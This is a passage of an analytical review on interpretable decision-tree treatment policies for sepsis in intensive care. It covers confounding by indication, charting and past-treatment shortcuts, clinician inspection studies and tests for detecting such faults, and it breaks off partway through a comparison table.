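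A tree that splits on the last dose may still be unsafe, because it may be copying past treatment, as the cloned sepsis trees of Matsson and colleagues largely were. But removing past treatment from the inputs is a poor fix, because it biases the estimates in a way that a diagram of the tree would not show.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The sharpest public argument about confounding in sepsis policies concerns the AI Clinician, which groups patients into 750 states and looks up the best action for each instead of using a tree. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. One patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a fifteen-hour stretch, and for much of that time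 their version recommended no treatment. They argue that it had learned to associate treatment with death, because clinicians treat the sickest patients most, and so it avoided treating them. They also object to the four-hour windows, which can pair a normal pressure with a vasopressor, and to the original paper's result that a policy of never giving either treatment scored better than the clinicians in most of 500 runs.

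Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reply that a single patient's case, with recommendations from a different model, proves nothing. They concede that four-hour intervals are coarse. They attribute the never-treat policy's score to weighted importance sampling, which can evaluate that policy only on untreated patients, who are the healthiest. They argue that this effect can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor on average than clinicians give.

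Their account of the never-treat score is sound, and Gottesman and colleagues had reported the same effect the year before. The argument from the average is weaker, because a policy can give more vasopressor overall and still withhold it from the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues' networks did this. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, they were five to seven times as likely as physicians to recommend a vasopressor. For high-risk patients, whom physicians commonly gave the maximum of both treatments, they rarely recommended it. Neither side breaks down the AI Clinician's advice by severity, so this criticism remains unresolved.

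In their reply about the single patient, Komorowski and colleagues also find it odd that staff tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while hardly increasing the drug, and they suspect external factors. If so, the records omit a reason that shaped the patient's treatment. If that reason also affected survival, it is a confounder of the kind that worries Jeter and colleagues.

Researchers also disagree about graphs that plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. In MIMIC-III, patients who got much less fluid than recommended died nearly twice as often. In a larger database from Philips, getting up to 1.2 litres less made no difference to mortality. Jeter and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy fails in other hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues answer that the MIMIC-III test set was small, with 3,417 patients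 against 80,257, and that doctors still don't know whether giving less fluid does harm.

These graphs are weak evidence for either side. Gottesman and colleagues drew them for a learned policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero. The shape arises because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, which is another case of confounding by indication.

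Charting habits in the Philips data also differed between hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions, and they excluded the many hospitals that did not record infusion pump rates. Jeter and colleagues calculate that 2.3% of the original patients reached the final analysis. Excluding unreliable records is reasonable, but as a result, which patients the policy was tested on depended partly on their hospital's software and budget.

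### Who wants these features in the state?

Jeter and colleagues ask only how the AI Clinician's developers handled missing values, and do not object to missingness flags or treatment history. If they are right about confounding, the state evidently lacks some of the clinicians' judgement, which is a reason to add features that reflect it. Fleming and colleagues and Liang and colleagues make this argument for charting, and Lu and colleagues make it for past treatment.

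The distrust comes from Groenwold's simulation and from a warning by Gottesman and colleagues that a policy's dependence on clinically irrelevant inputs can be a sign that something is wrong. But they also say that the state must include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. A lactate order can fall under both statements, because it may be the only trace of a doctor's worry but is not a medical reason to give a drug. The two statements are compatible if the first applies to the rule and the second to the estimate behind it. A behaviour-cloned tree has no such estimate, so a charting feature only helps it imitate clinicians better.

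The best evidence that charting features can help patients comes from CONCERN, a warning system that doesn't recommend treatment. It computes an hourly risk score for hospital patients from patterns in nurses' charting, such as how often and when they assess someone. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the idea behind CONCERN, notes that colleagues rarely look at the concerns nurses write in the record, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before vital signs change. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* adds that nurses find it hard to justify a concern that the vital signs don't yet support.

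In a trial that randomised groups of patients, those whose care team received the CONCERN score had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis than those under usual care, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because teams noticed trouble earlier, though the figure alone can't confirm that.

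This is much stronger evidence than any off-policy estimate for a sepsis policy, but it supports a different use. A high score prompts someone to look at the patient and find out whether the extra charting reflected worry or a new ward routine. A tree that recommends a vasopressor because staff ordered a test treats their worry as a reason for a particular drug, without that check. Gottesman and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a policy that could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it identified patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

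CONCERN also depends on nurses' habits. Its developers say it would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. If nurses learn that extra charting raises the score, some may chart more to summon help, which is the feedback loop Groenwold describes. This does limited harm in a warning system, because the nurse has still drawn attention to a patient who worries them, but in a policy tree the same extra entries could change the patient's drugs.

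## Does reading a tree reliably expose splits on charting and past treatment?

The main argument for policy trees is that a clinician can read one, notice a split that makes no medical sense and object before anyone uses the tree on a patient. Serious faults have been caught this way, but the best-known cases involve readable models that predict a patient's risk, and there is reason to expect that faults in a policy tree are harder to see.

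### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

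Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but anyone could correct its weight for asthma by hand. The researchers could have repaired the networks for asthma too, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned.

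Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom died. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, slightly above a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). A reader could go through its 56 terms one at a time.

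Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but call for further investigation before anyone removes the terms.

The curves also exposed charting artifacts. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because the dataset used zero when staff had not done the test or had assumed the result was normal. Predicted risk was lower at zero, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value fell between 40 and 120.

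The readers needed outside knowledge to see each of these faults. They knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that a normal adult heart rate is about 60 to 100, so a hospital could not be full of patients whose heart rates all fell outside that range.

### Risk that falls at a round number

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model to look for traces of treatment rules. They reasoned that a patient's underlying risk should change smoothly as a laboratory value gets worse, so if mortality jumps or falls at a round number, doctors may be starting treatment there.

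They found such patterns in three versions of MIMIC, which together span about three decades at one hospital. In MIMIC-IV, predicted mortality was highest for patients with a moderately raised creatinine of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels, although higher creatinine means worse kidney function. In all three versions, predicted mortality also fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155, a severe excess, had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range.

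MIMIC-IV also records treatment, so Lengerich and colleagues could check their explanation. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6, and patients with very high sodium got more water and electrolytes. This evidence is stronger than that for chest pain, where the extra care is only suspected, but it is still correlational. They also note that some of the jumps may come from ranges with few patients.

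Here too the readers knew what to expect. A creatinine above 5 indicates advanced kidney disease, so it can't plausibly protect anyone, and SOFA and another severity score both use a creatinine of 3.5 as a cut-off. A program also helped the readers by searching every curve for jumps and for points where risk stopped rising and began to fall.

A small tree can hide a dip in mortality that a curve would show. Suppose 80 of 800 patients with creatinine below 3 die (10%), 45 of 150 patients between 3 and 6 (30%), and 8 of 50 patients above 6 (16%). A curve of mortality against creatinine drops after 6. A tree with a single cut at 3 gives a mortality of 10% below the cut and 26.5% above it, as doctors would expect.

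### Faults that agree with medical practice

In the asthma and creatinine cases, the model contradicted something readers knew, but a charting shortcut in a policy tree may not. For example, a cloned tree might recommend a vasopressor when staff have measured lactate. Doctors measure lactate in patients who may be going into shock and give many of those patients vasopressors, so a clinician reading the branch will recognise ordinary practice.

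The asthma pattern would also look harmless in a tree that imitates doctors, which would send asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care because the doctors did. A reader would see the fault only in a tree that learned from survival and recommended sending these patients home. Reading a tree is therefore probably better at catching confounding in policies that optimise an outcome than at catching shortcuts in policies that imitate clinicians.

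A split on past treatment is also easy to accept. Continuing a vasopressor that is already running is usually right, so a reader has no reason to object to a branch that does this. The diagram doesn't show how the tree performs when the treatment should change.

### Two physicians and 85 curves

The closest evidence from intensive care comes from another risk model. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an additive model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care, or die, within three days of discharge to an ordinary ward. The model has 80 single-feature curves and five terms for pairs of features, and the study used 15,589 stays at a German university hospital.

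Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 terms. One physician worked in the units concerned, and the other was responsible for the department's data systems. They agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for, and took four hours, or about three minutes per term. A term could have more than one problem:

| Problem | Terms flagged | Terms removed for this reason |
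|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unequal care | 0 | 0 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Effect impossible to interpret | 17 | 10 |

The team flagged 33 terms and removed the 18 whose problems were clear and affected many patients. The smaller model ranked patients no worse than the original, with an AUROC of 0.680 compared with 0.646.

Five of the 18 were curves for partial thromboplastin time, the clotting test that doctors use to adjust heparin. One gave patients a lower risk if their highest value was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team saw from a plot of the values that the measurement procedure had changed in 2019, and traced the lower risk to the old procedure for heart surgery patients. Readers could find this charting artefact because they knew the hospital and because the display included the distribution of the data, which a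 tree diagram usually leaves out.

The team left several features that record past treatment in the model. The most important single-feature curve used the number of days since the patient last had a breathing tube. Others used days since a preventive dose of an anti-clotting drug, days since mechanical ventilation, and drugs for constipation. Keeping these features is defensible for predicting readmission, since a patient who needed a breathing tube until just before discharge is likely to be frail. But the inspection therefore doesn't show how readers would judge such features in a model that chooses the treatment.

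The study also can't show how many faults the readers missed among the 52 terms they passed without comment, because nobody had planted faults to test the readers. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have flagged different terms, because there were no strict rules for exclusion.

### Clinicians reading treatment policies

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had clinicians inspect a policy for treating low blood pressure, built from 15,653 stays in MIMIC-III. The policy sorts patients into 19 groups and recommends no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both for each group. It resembles a tree in this respect, though it is not one. The 123 starting variables included indicators of how recently staff had taken a measurement, and the fluid and vasopressor doses the patient had already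 received.

Reading the tree did expose the role of past treatment in two groups of patients. For these groups, the policy recommended both fluid and a vasopressor, while clinicians often gave a vasopressor alone. On average, the patients had already received high doses, which might explain why clinicians did not give both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy gave less weight than clinicians do to earlier doses as a reason against further treatment, and that similar cases need investigation.

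Two other groups contained the patients with the lowest blood pressures. Two of the three versions of the policy, which used different rewards, recommended no treatment for them. This looks wrong to any reader, as the asthma rule did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been beyond saving, so the algorithm found little benefit in any treatment. But Gottesman and colleagues had seen policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because hardly any such patients went untreated. Some of the patients in these groups may also have been moving to comfort care. The displayed tree is consistent with all three explanations.

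Progress notes did not settle such questions. Zhang and colleagues identified 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the policy's advice and read the notes from around that time. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular actions.

A split on past treatment can be easy to spot without medical knowledge, because the variable's name identifies it. In a tree that Matsson and colleagues fitted to data on rheumatoid arthritis, the previous drug dominated the left side, which divided into separate branches for different drugs and repeated many of the same rules in each.

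Matsson and colleagues argue that a readable model of clinicians' behaviour makes it easier to judge whether the state includes all the confounders. This is true of the variables in the tree, since a clinician can notice when an expected one is missing. But judging whether a missing variable matters takes knowledge of the ward, and a tree can't split on a clinician's concern that was never recorded.

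### Experiments with known faults

To measure how well people detect faults, researchers need to know where the faults are. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) met this condition in four experiments, in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula, with its weight for each feature. The formula used either two features or eight.

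People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

The test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was much too high:

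| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less, but only without the warning |

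Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment, and they designed the fourth experiment to test this. The effect disappeared when a warning drew attention to the apartment, which supports their explanation. The study tested laypeople with a linear formula for house prices, and they say results might differ for decision trees, experts or medicine, among other things.

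The researchers had found the fault by reading the formula. They saw that it put a high value on bathrooms and designed the apartment to exploit this. Reading therefore exposed the fault to people studying the model for weaknesses, but not to people using it to estimate a price. A doctor using a policy tree at the bedside is in the same position as the people estimating prices. The tree may lead to a leaf through a lactate value that is fourteen hours old, and following the branches takes the doctor's attention away from checking when the test was done.

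Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in neural networks that classify images. In one task, the networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the tag.

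They then asked 200 people to rate classifiers of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not fit for use) to 5 (definitely fit). About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Some people saw only the predictions, and others saw one of three kinds of explanation. The median ratings were:

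| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Map of the pixels that mattered | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of whether a named concept mattered | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images with the most influence | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept test led people to reject the faulty model conclusively, and only when they had been warned. The pixel maps also tended to highlight the tag even in networks that didn't rely on it. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

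Some of this doesn't apply to trees. A pixel map only approximates what a network does, whereas a tree's diagram is the complete rule and can't highlight a feature the tree ignores. The effect of the warning is more relevant. People who saw no explanation still gave the faulty model a 4 after the warning, and people with explanations but no warning did not clearly reject it. They needed to know what to look for and to have a tool that could show it. A tree is such a tool, but a clinician who has never heard of informative missingness doesn't know what to look for.

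Most studies of explanations with clinicians have not tested whether the explanations expose a model's faults. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also got a map of the pixels that mattered. The last gain was not statistically significant. The experiment measured diagnostic accuracy, which explanations might not improve even if they were good at exposing faults.

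### What the label on a node leaves out

Even a reader who knew all of medicine and never got tired would have only the diagram to go on. Each node shows a variable's name and a cut-off, and neither shows how the number got into the table:

| Label on the node | What may lie behind it | Where a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose in previous window > 0 | Past treatment | The label itself |
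| Lactate measured = yes | Charting | The label itself |
| Lactate ≤ 2.05 | A median that fills the gaps for untested patients | A plot of the values around the cut-off |
| Mean arterial pressure ≤ 65 | An average that includes hours after the drug started | The methods section or the code |
| input_4hourly > 500 | Fluid from the previous window, or from the window being decided | The code |
| Glasgow Coma Scale ≤ 8 | Sedation, and a unit's habit of recording it | The nurses who fill in the chart |

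The Glasgow Coma Scale measures consciousness by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. Scores range from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully responsive). Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient properly, and should record that medication made scoring impossible. According to *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (2024), guidance on this is unclear, and staff sometimes enter 3 or 15 instead.

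Suppose one unit enters a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3 for its sedated patients and another enters 15. A split at 8 sends all of these patients to the left in the first unit and to the right in the second, although their condition and treatment are the same. A reader would take the left branch to mean patients with severe brain injury or in a coma, but many of the first unit's patients are there because staff gave them a sedative. Nearly everyone would take the node for a measure of physiology, because the score is one of the standard vital signs in sepsis research.

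If a developer labels past treatment and charting features as such, anyone can find them in a small tree within seconds. A search for suspicious names would not find the other four in the table.

### Explanations come too easily

A reader who notices an odd split still has to decide whether it is a fault. Hegselmann and colleagues recorded that their team tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also found it harder to justify removing a curve they didn't understand, and trusted more that the algorithm had found a useful relationship. Uninterpretable curves therefore got more benefit of the doubt than clear ones, which is the opposite of what a safety check needs. The age curve, the second most important single-feature curve, stayed in the model despite a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

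The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is similarly puzzling, because its curve for age rises suddenly at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first rise through its effects on activity and health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that the second rise may be an artefact, and list overfitting and unmeasured variables among the other possible causes of such details. Few people reading a tree on a hospital ward would consider all these explanations.

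Charting splits are especially easy to explain, because a clinician can usually find a reason for either direction. If a tree recommends a vasopressor for patients with a recent lactate test, the reader may think staff tested them because they were going into shock. If it recommends the drug for patients without one, the reader may think they were too unstable for staff to wait for a result. Since both directions seem plausible, the reader can't use plausibility to tell a correct tree from a faulty one.

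### One tree out of many

Readers normally see only the tree that the algorithm produced from one dataset with one set of limits. Other trees may fit the records almost equally well. Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set.

Take another 1,000 invented windows, with a vasopressor running in 200 of them. The tree can use only one test. It can split on whether mean arterial pressure was below 65, or on whether staff took a blood gas, a sample that shows oxygen and acidity:

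| Windows with | Number | With vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure and a blood gas | 150 | 120 |
| Low pressure only | 100 | 30 |
| A blood gas only | 100 | 32 |
| Neither | 650 | 18 |

Splitting on pressure reduces Gini impurity by 0.107, and splitting on the blood gas reduces it by 0.111, so the algorithm chooses the blood gas. The resulting tree agrees with clinicians in 85.4% of windows, while the pressure tree would agree in 85.0%. Yet the two trees give different advice in 200 windows, or one in five.

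If staff had withheld the drug in three of the 32 treated windows with only a blood gas, the algorithm would have split on pressure instead. The reader would then have seen a tree with one physiological split and found nothing to question. The charting habit would still be in the records, and a split on it could easily return to the top of the tree with next year's data.

Larger trees have more choices between nearly tied variables. A tree with three levels of tests has seven nodes, and if two variables are nearly tied at each node, the algorithm is choosing among up to 128 trees. Reading one of them shows what that tree does, but it is weak evidence about which shortcuts the data contain.

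According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable rules from the pneumonia project in the 1990s did not include any about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned that both lowered the risk. The researchers recognised the problem only when they saw the later additive model, which was also readable and came from the same project's data.

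The German readmission model shows how a feature's absence can mislead. Vasopressor use is a known risk factor for readmission and was available to the algorithm, but it did not appear in the final model. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that other variables may carry the same information, so its absence does not show that vasopressors had no influence. They also warn that the automatic selection, which cut 1,423 features to 80 before anyone inspected them, may have removed important confounders that inspection then could not detect. A size limit on a tree can hide confounders in the same way.

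### How often do readers miss the fault?

None of these studies measured how often clinicians find a split on charting or past treatment in a policy tree. Caruana and colleagues and Lengerich and colleagues report faults they found in risk models. The physicians in the readmission study flagged terms without knowing how many were faulty. Zhang and colleagues had clinicians read a real treatment policy, but the policy had no known fault. The experiments with known faults used apartment prices and pictures.

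*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* came closer to the right design. The researchers gave clinicians deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases without telling them. They made these explanations by shuffling which contribution went with which feature, and experts checked that none happened to describe a plausible rare case. But the researchers scored the accuracy of the doses and the clinicians' confidence, neither of which shows whether a clinician noticed the fault. Charting shortcuts are also dangerous mainly because they are plausible, and the expert check removed plausible faults.

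To measure how often clinicians notice shortcuts in policy trees, researchers would have to grow trees from records with a planted shortcut, such as a lactate order that predicts treatment only under one unit's testing routine. Clinicians would then read these trees, without being warned about the shortcuts, alongside sound trees that also use past doses. The sound trees are necessary because a reader who objects to every treatment variable would catch all the shortcuts but also reject splits that a safe policy needs.

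## Which tests find what reading misses?

Researchers usually judge a treatment policy by off-policy evaluation on held-out patients. This guards against a tree that has memorised its training patients, but it does little to catch the faults that readers miss, because the held-out records were prepared in the same way as the training records.

### Why held-out patients don't expose the fault

The earlier patient had a pressure of 55 at 08:00, got norepinephrine at 08:30, and averaged 72 over the window. A tree trained on rows that pair state and action from the same window can learn to recommend a vasopressor at pressures between 65 and 75. Suppose a held-out patient had the same morning. The evaluation uses that patient's average of 72, so the tree recommends a vasopressor. This matches the recorded action, so the patient gets more weight in the evaluation, and the patient's survival counts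 in the tree's favor. A doctor at 08:00 would have had only the 55, at which the tree recommends waiting. No row pairs the 55 with the treatment decision, so the evaluation never tests the tree on the pressure the doctor would have seen.

Correct pairing doesn't remove the whole problem, because a table also merges patients whom clinicians could tell apart. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when this matters for a single decision. The evaluation depends on the weight

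$$w(h,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

where $h$ is everything the clinicians acted on, $\mu$ is their probability of choosing action $a$, and $\pi$ is the new policy's. They prove that the records pin down the policy's value only if this weight is the same for all the histories that share a row.

For example, suppose 200 patients share a row of the table, and clinicians worried about 100 of them. They treated 80 of those 100 and 20 of the others, and 30 of the 100 treated patients died. A tree would treat everyone in the row. The correct weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for treated patients who caused worry and 1/0.2 = 5 for the other treated patients, but an analyst with only the table gives them all a weight of 2 and estimates mortality at 30%. That is right if treated patients die at the same rate in both groups. If 28 of the deaths were among patients who caused worry and two were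 among the others, treating everyone would lead to a mortality of 22.5%. The table is identical in both cases, and as Lee and colleagues stress, adding more patients cannot recover the lost distinction. The difference between two trees can still be exact when neither tree's value is, because the row's unknown mortality cancels out if both trees give the same advice there.

The estimate also depends on choices unrelated to the patients. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that the measured performance of reinforcement learning varied significantly with the evaluation metric and the way they set up the decision problem. Sun and Tang tested one such choice by evaluating each policy on windows of four widths, but all their records came from one hospital.

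Eight other tests change something that this kind of evaluation keeps fixed. Six need only the original records, one needs a hospital with different practices, and one needs a simulator. How many a tree should pass depends on how it will be used. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes policies that generate hypotheses, support a clinician or control a device, and argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence.

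### Comparing each value's time with the decision

The cheapest test goes back to the raw database. For a sample of rows, the researcher looks up when each value became available and compares it with the moment when staff changed the treatment. For the norepinephrine started at 08:30, the result might look like this:

| Value in the row | What the raw records show | Known at 08:30? |
|---|---|---|
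| Mean pressure 72 | Readings from 08:00 to 11:30 | No, mostly later |
| Creatinine 1.9 | Blood drawn at 07:50, result filed at 08:50 | No |
| Chronic illness index | Billing codes from after discharge | No |
| Lactate 4.0 | Measured at 18:30 the evening before | Yes, but fourteen hours old |
| Lactate ordered | Order placed at 08:10 | Yes |

The creatinine row is easy to miss because a check against the time of the blood draw would pass it, although nobody on the ward had seen the result yet. Researchers therefore need the time the result was filed, which some databases don't keep.

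The comparison finds leakage of the kind that Tang and colleagues found in most sepsis papers, and shows how old the carried-forward values are. It should also start from each decision and check whether the readings taken just before it reached the row. When Frost and colleagues did this for insulin, over 70% of the readings that prompted a dose change had been placed after the change, even with the corrected pairing.

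Any feature that staff knew in time passes a timestamp check, whatever it means, so the lactate order at 08:10 and the previous dose both pass. A difference of a few minutes also proves little, because a nurse who starts a drug in an emergency may record it afterwards with a rounded time.

### Training on charting and treatment history alone

For this test, the researcher trains a second model with the same algorithm, patients and size limit, but leaves out vital signs and test results. Its inputs are reading counts, hours since each test, missing-value flags and earlier doses. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, a model can predict treatment from these records with almost no information about the patient's body.

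In the largest trial of this idea, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021, *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*) trained neural-network risk models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data that clinicians' own actions generate. With demographics, admission information and first-day charges, the networks scored 0.89 for predicting death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published scores for models with the full medical record. The team argues that such models help clinicians only if they add something new and don't merely learn the next step a clinician is likely to take. A behaviour-cloned tree is trained only to predict that next step, so researchers should expect it to score even higher using only data generated by clinicians' actions.

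In the sepsis trees of Matsson and colleagues, previous doses alone kept 40.6 of the full tree's 42.1 points above guessing, and current observations alone kept 28.2. These add up to far more than 42.1 because the two sources overlap, so they don't measure how much each source contributes to the full tree's score.

A high score therefore shows that the records contain a shortcut, but not that the tree uses it. It helps to run the test separately on charting features and on past doses. Past doses should predict treatment well because most infusions continue, but a high score from charting alone is harder to defend. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because charting could determine the advice in a single leaf, such as the one for untreated patients with low blood pressure, and hardly affect the average.

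Few policies are published with even this comparison. Luo and colleagues list missing naive and supervised baselines among the field's main weaknesses.

### Removing features and looking for substitutes

Shuffling a feature and deleting it test different things. The invented rule that gives a vasopressor whenever one was running in the previous window was right in 95.5% of 1,000 windows. When the previous-vasopressor column is shuffled at random across the windows and the rule is left unchanged, it is right in only about 70%, so the rule depends on that column.

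If the researcher deletes the previous-dose column and grows a new tree, the score may not fall at all. In a unit that uses only norepinephrine, a patient on the drug has at least three cardiovascular points in the original SOFA score, and an untreated patient has at most one. If the state includes those points for the previous window, a single split between one and three restores the full 95.5%. A researcher who only refitted the tree would conclude that the previous dose hardly mattered, and one who only shuffled the column would think that deleting it solves the problem. Gross applied pruning and shuffling to a trained sepsis network, which shows what that network depended on but not what a retrained one would use instead.

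Training a small model to predict the deleted column from the remaining columns is a direct way to look for substitutes. If it predicts almost perfectly, the remaining columns still contain the deleted information. A decision tree is convenient for this because its splits show the substitutes. Likely candidates are SOFA, the running fluid balance, a spike of values at the median, and a change of exactly zero since the last window.

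Sicker patients get more drugs, so blood pressure and lactate also predict the previous dose to some extent. A researcher who kept deleting predictors would therefore have no clear place to stop and would end up deleting the physiology. Shuffling charting features can create contradictory records, such as one that marks lactate as unmeasured in a window but contains a fresh value of 4.0. Shuffling all the charting features together, so that each window gets another window's complete charting pattern, at least keeps those features consistent with each other.

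Neither version of the test shows whether the dependence was a fault. Lu and colleagues' networks recommended a vasopressor at every time point once past treatment was removed from the inputs, so a policy can change sharply because the removed feature was a legitimate input.

### Scoring only the windows where treatment changed

A tree that copies the last dose does well on average but fails whenever staff change the dose. Scoring it only on windows where the dose changed can reveal this, but defining a change by dose level can mislead. On the usual five-level scale, level 2 of the vasopressor runs from 0.08 to just under 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A nurse who raises the rate from 0.09 to 0.19 more than doubles it without leaving the level, while a step from 0.19 to 0.21 counts as a change. It is safer to define changes from the raw infusion rates and to count starts, stops,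 increases and decreases separately.

The researcher has to report false alarms alongside this score, because a rule that always recommends the opposite of the last treatment would be right in every window where staff started or stopped the drug, and wrong everywhere else. In the earlier invented data, the model that used blood pressure and lactate found 30 of the 45 changes and predicted 40 changes that didn't happen, so 43% of its predicted changes were real.

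Changes are rare, so the estimate is rough. If a model finds 30 of 45 changes, the 95% interval for the share found is about 52% to 79%, and it should be wider if several changes come from the same patient. The score would also count two errors if a model predicted a start one window before the staff acted, although the advice may have been good.

The more serious limitation is that scoring a tree on the changed windows catches dose copying but can reward a charting shortcut. A worried doctor often orders a lactate measurement and starts a new infusion close together, so a flag for the order predicts infusion starts particularly well. If a developer discourages a tree from copying doses and it splits on the order instead, its score on those windows will probably rise.

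### Changing the patient and keeping the charting

Researchers can also take a real patient record, change only one measurement, such as lactate, and check whether the tree's advice shifts in the medically expected direction. This is quick because a tree's advice can change only at a cut-off, so testing one value on each side of every lactate cut-off covers the whole range.

Ren and Liao built a set of such tests for sepsis policies in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, the study in which the MedDT model recommended less treatment as lactate rose. They were concerned about end-of-life care, where staff withdraw vasopressors but the records don't label the withdrawal. A dying patient's lactate may be very high at that point, so a model can learn that very high lactate calls for less treatment, and recommend this for patients whom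 doctors are still trying to save. Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when a model copies a harmful pattern, such as treatment withdrawal, as if it were a good strategy.

They compared two transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of past steps, on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to imitate the clinicians' doses and received the previous doses as input. Their own model, HCT-RL, received no previous doses and learned partly from a reward. Neither is a tree. For the lactate test, they replaced every lactate value in a patient's six windows with one fixed level, repeated this for 15 levels from very low to very high, and averaged the recommended treatment over the test patients:

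| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting clinicians' doses (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value of the policy (higher is better) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
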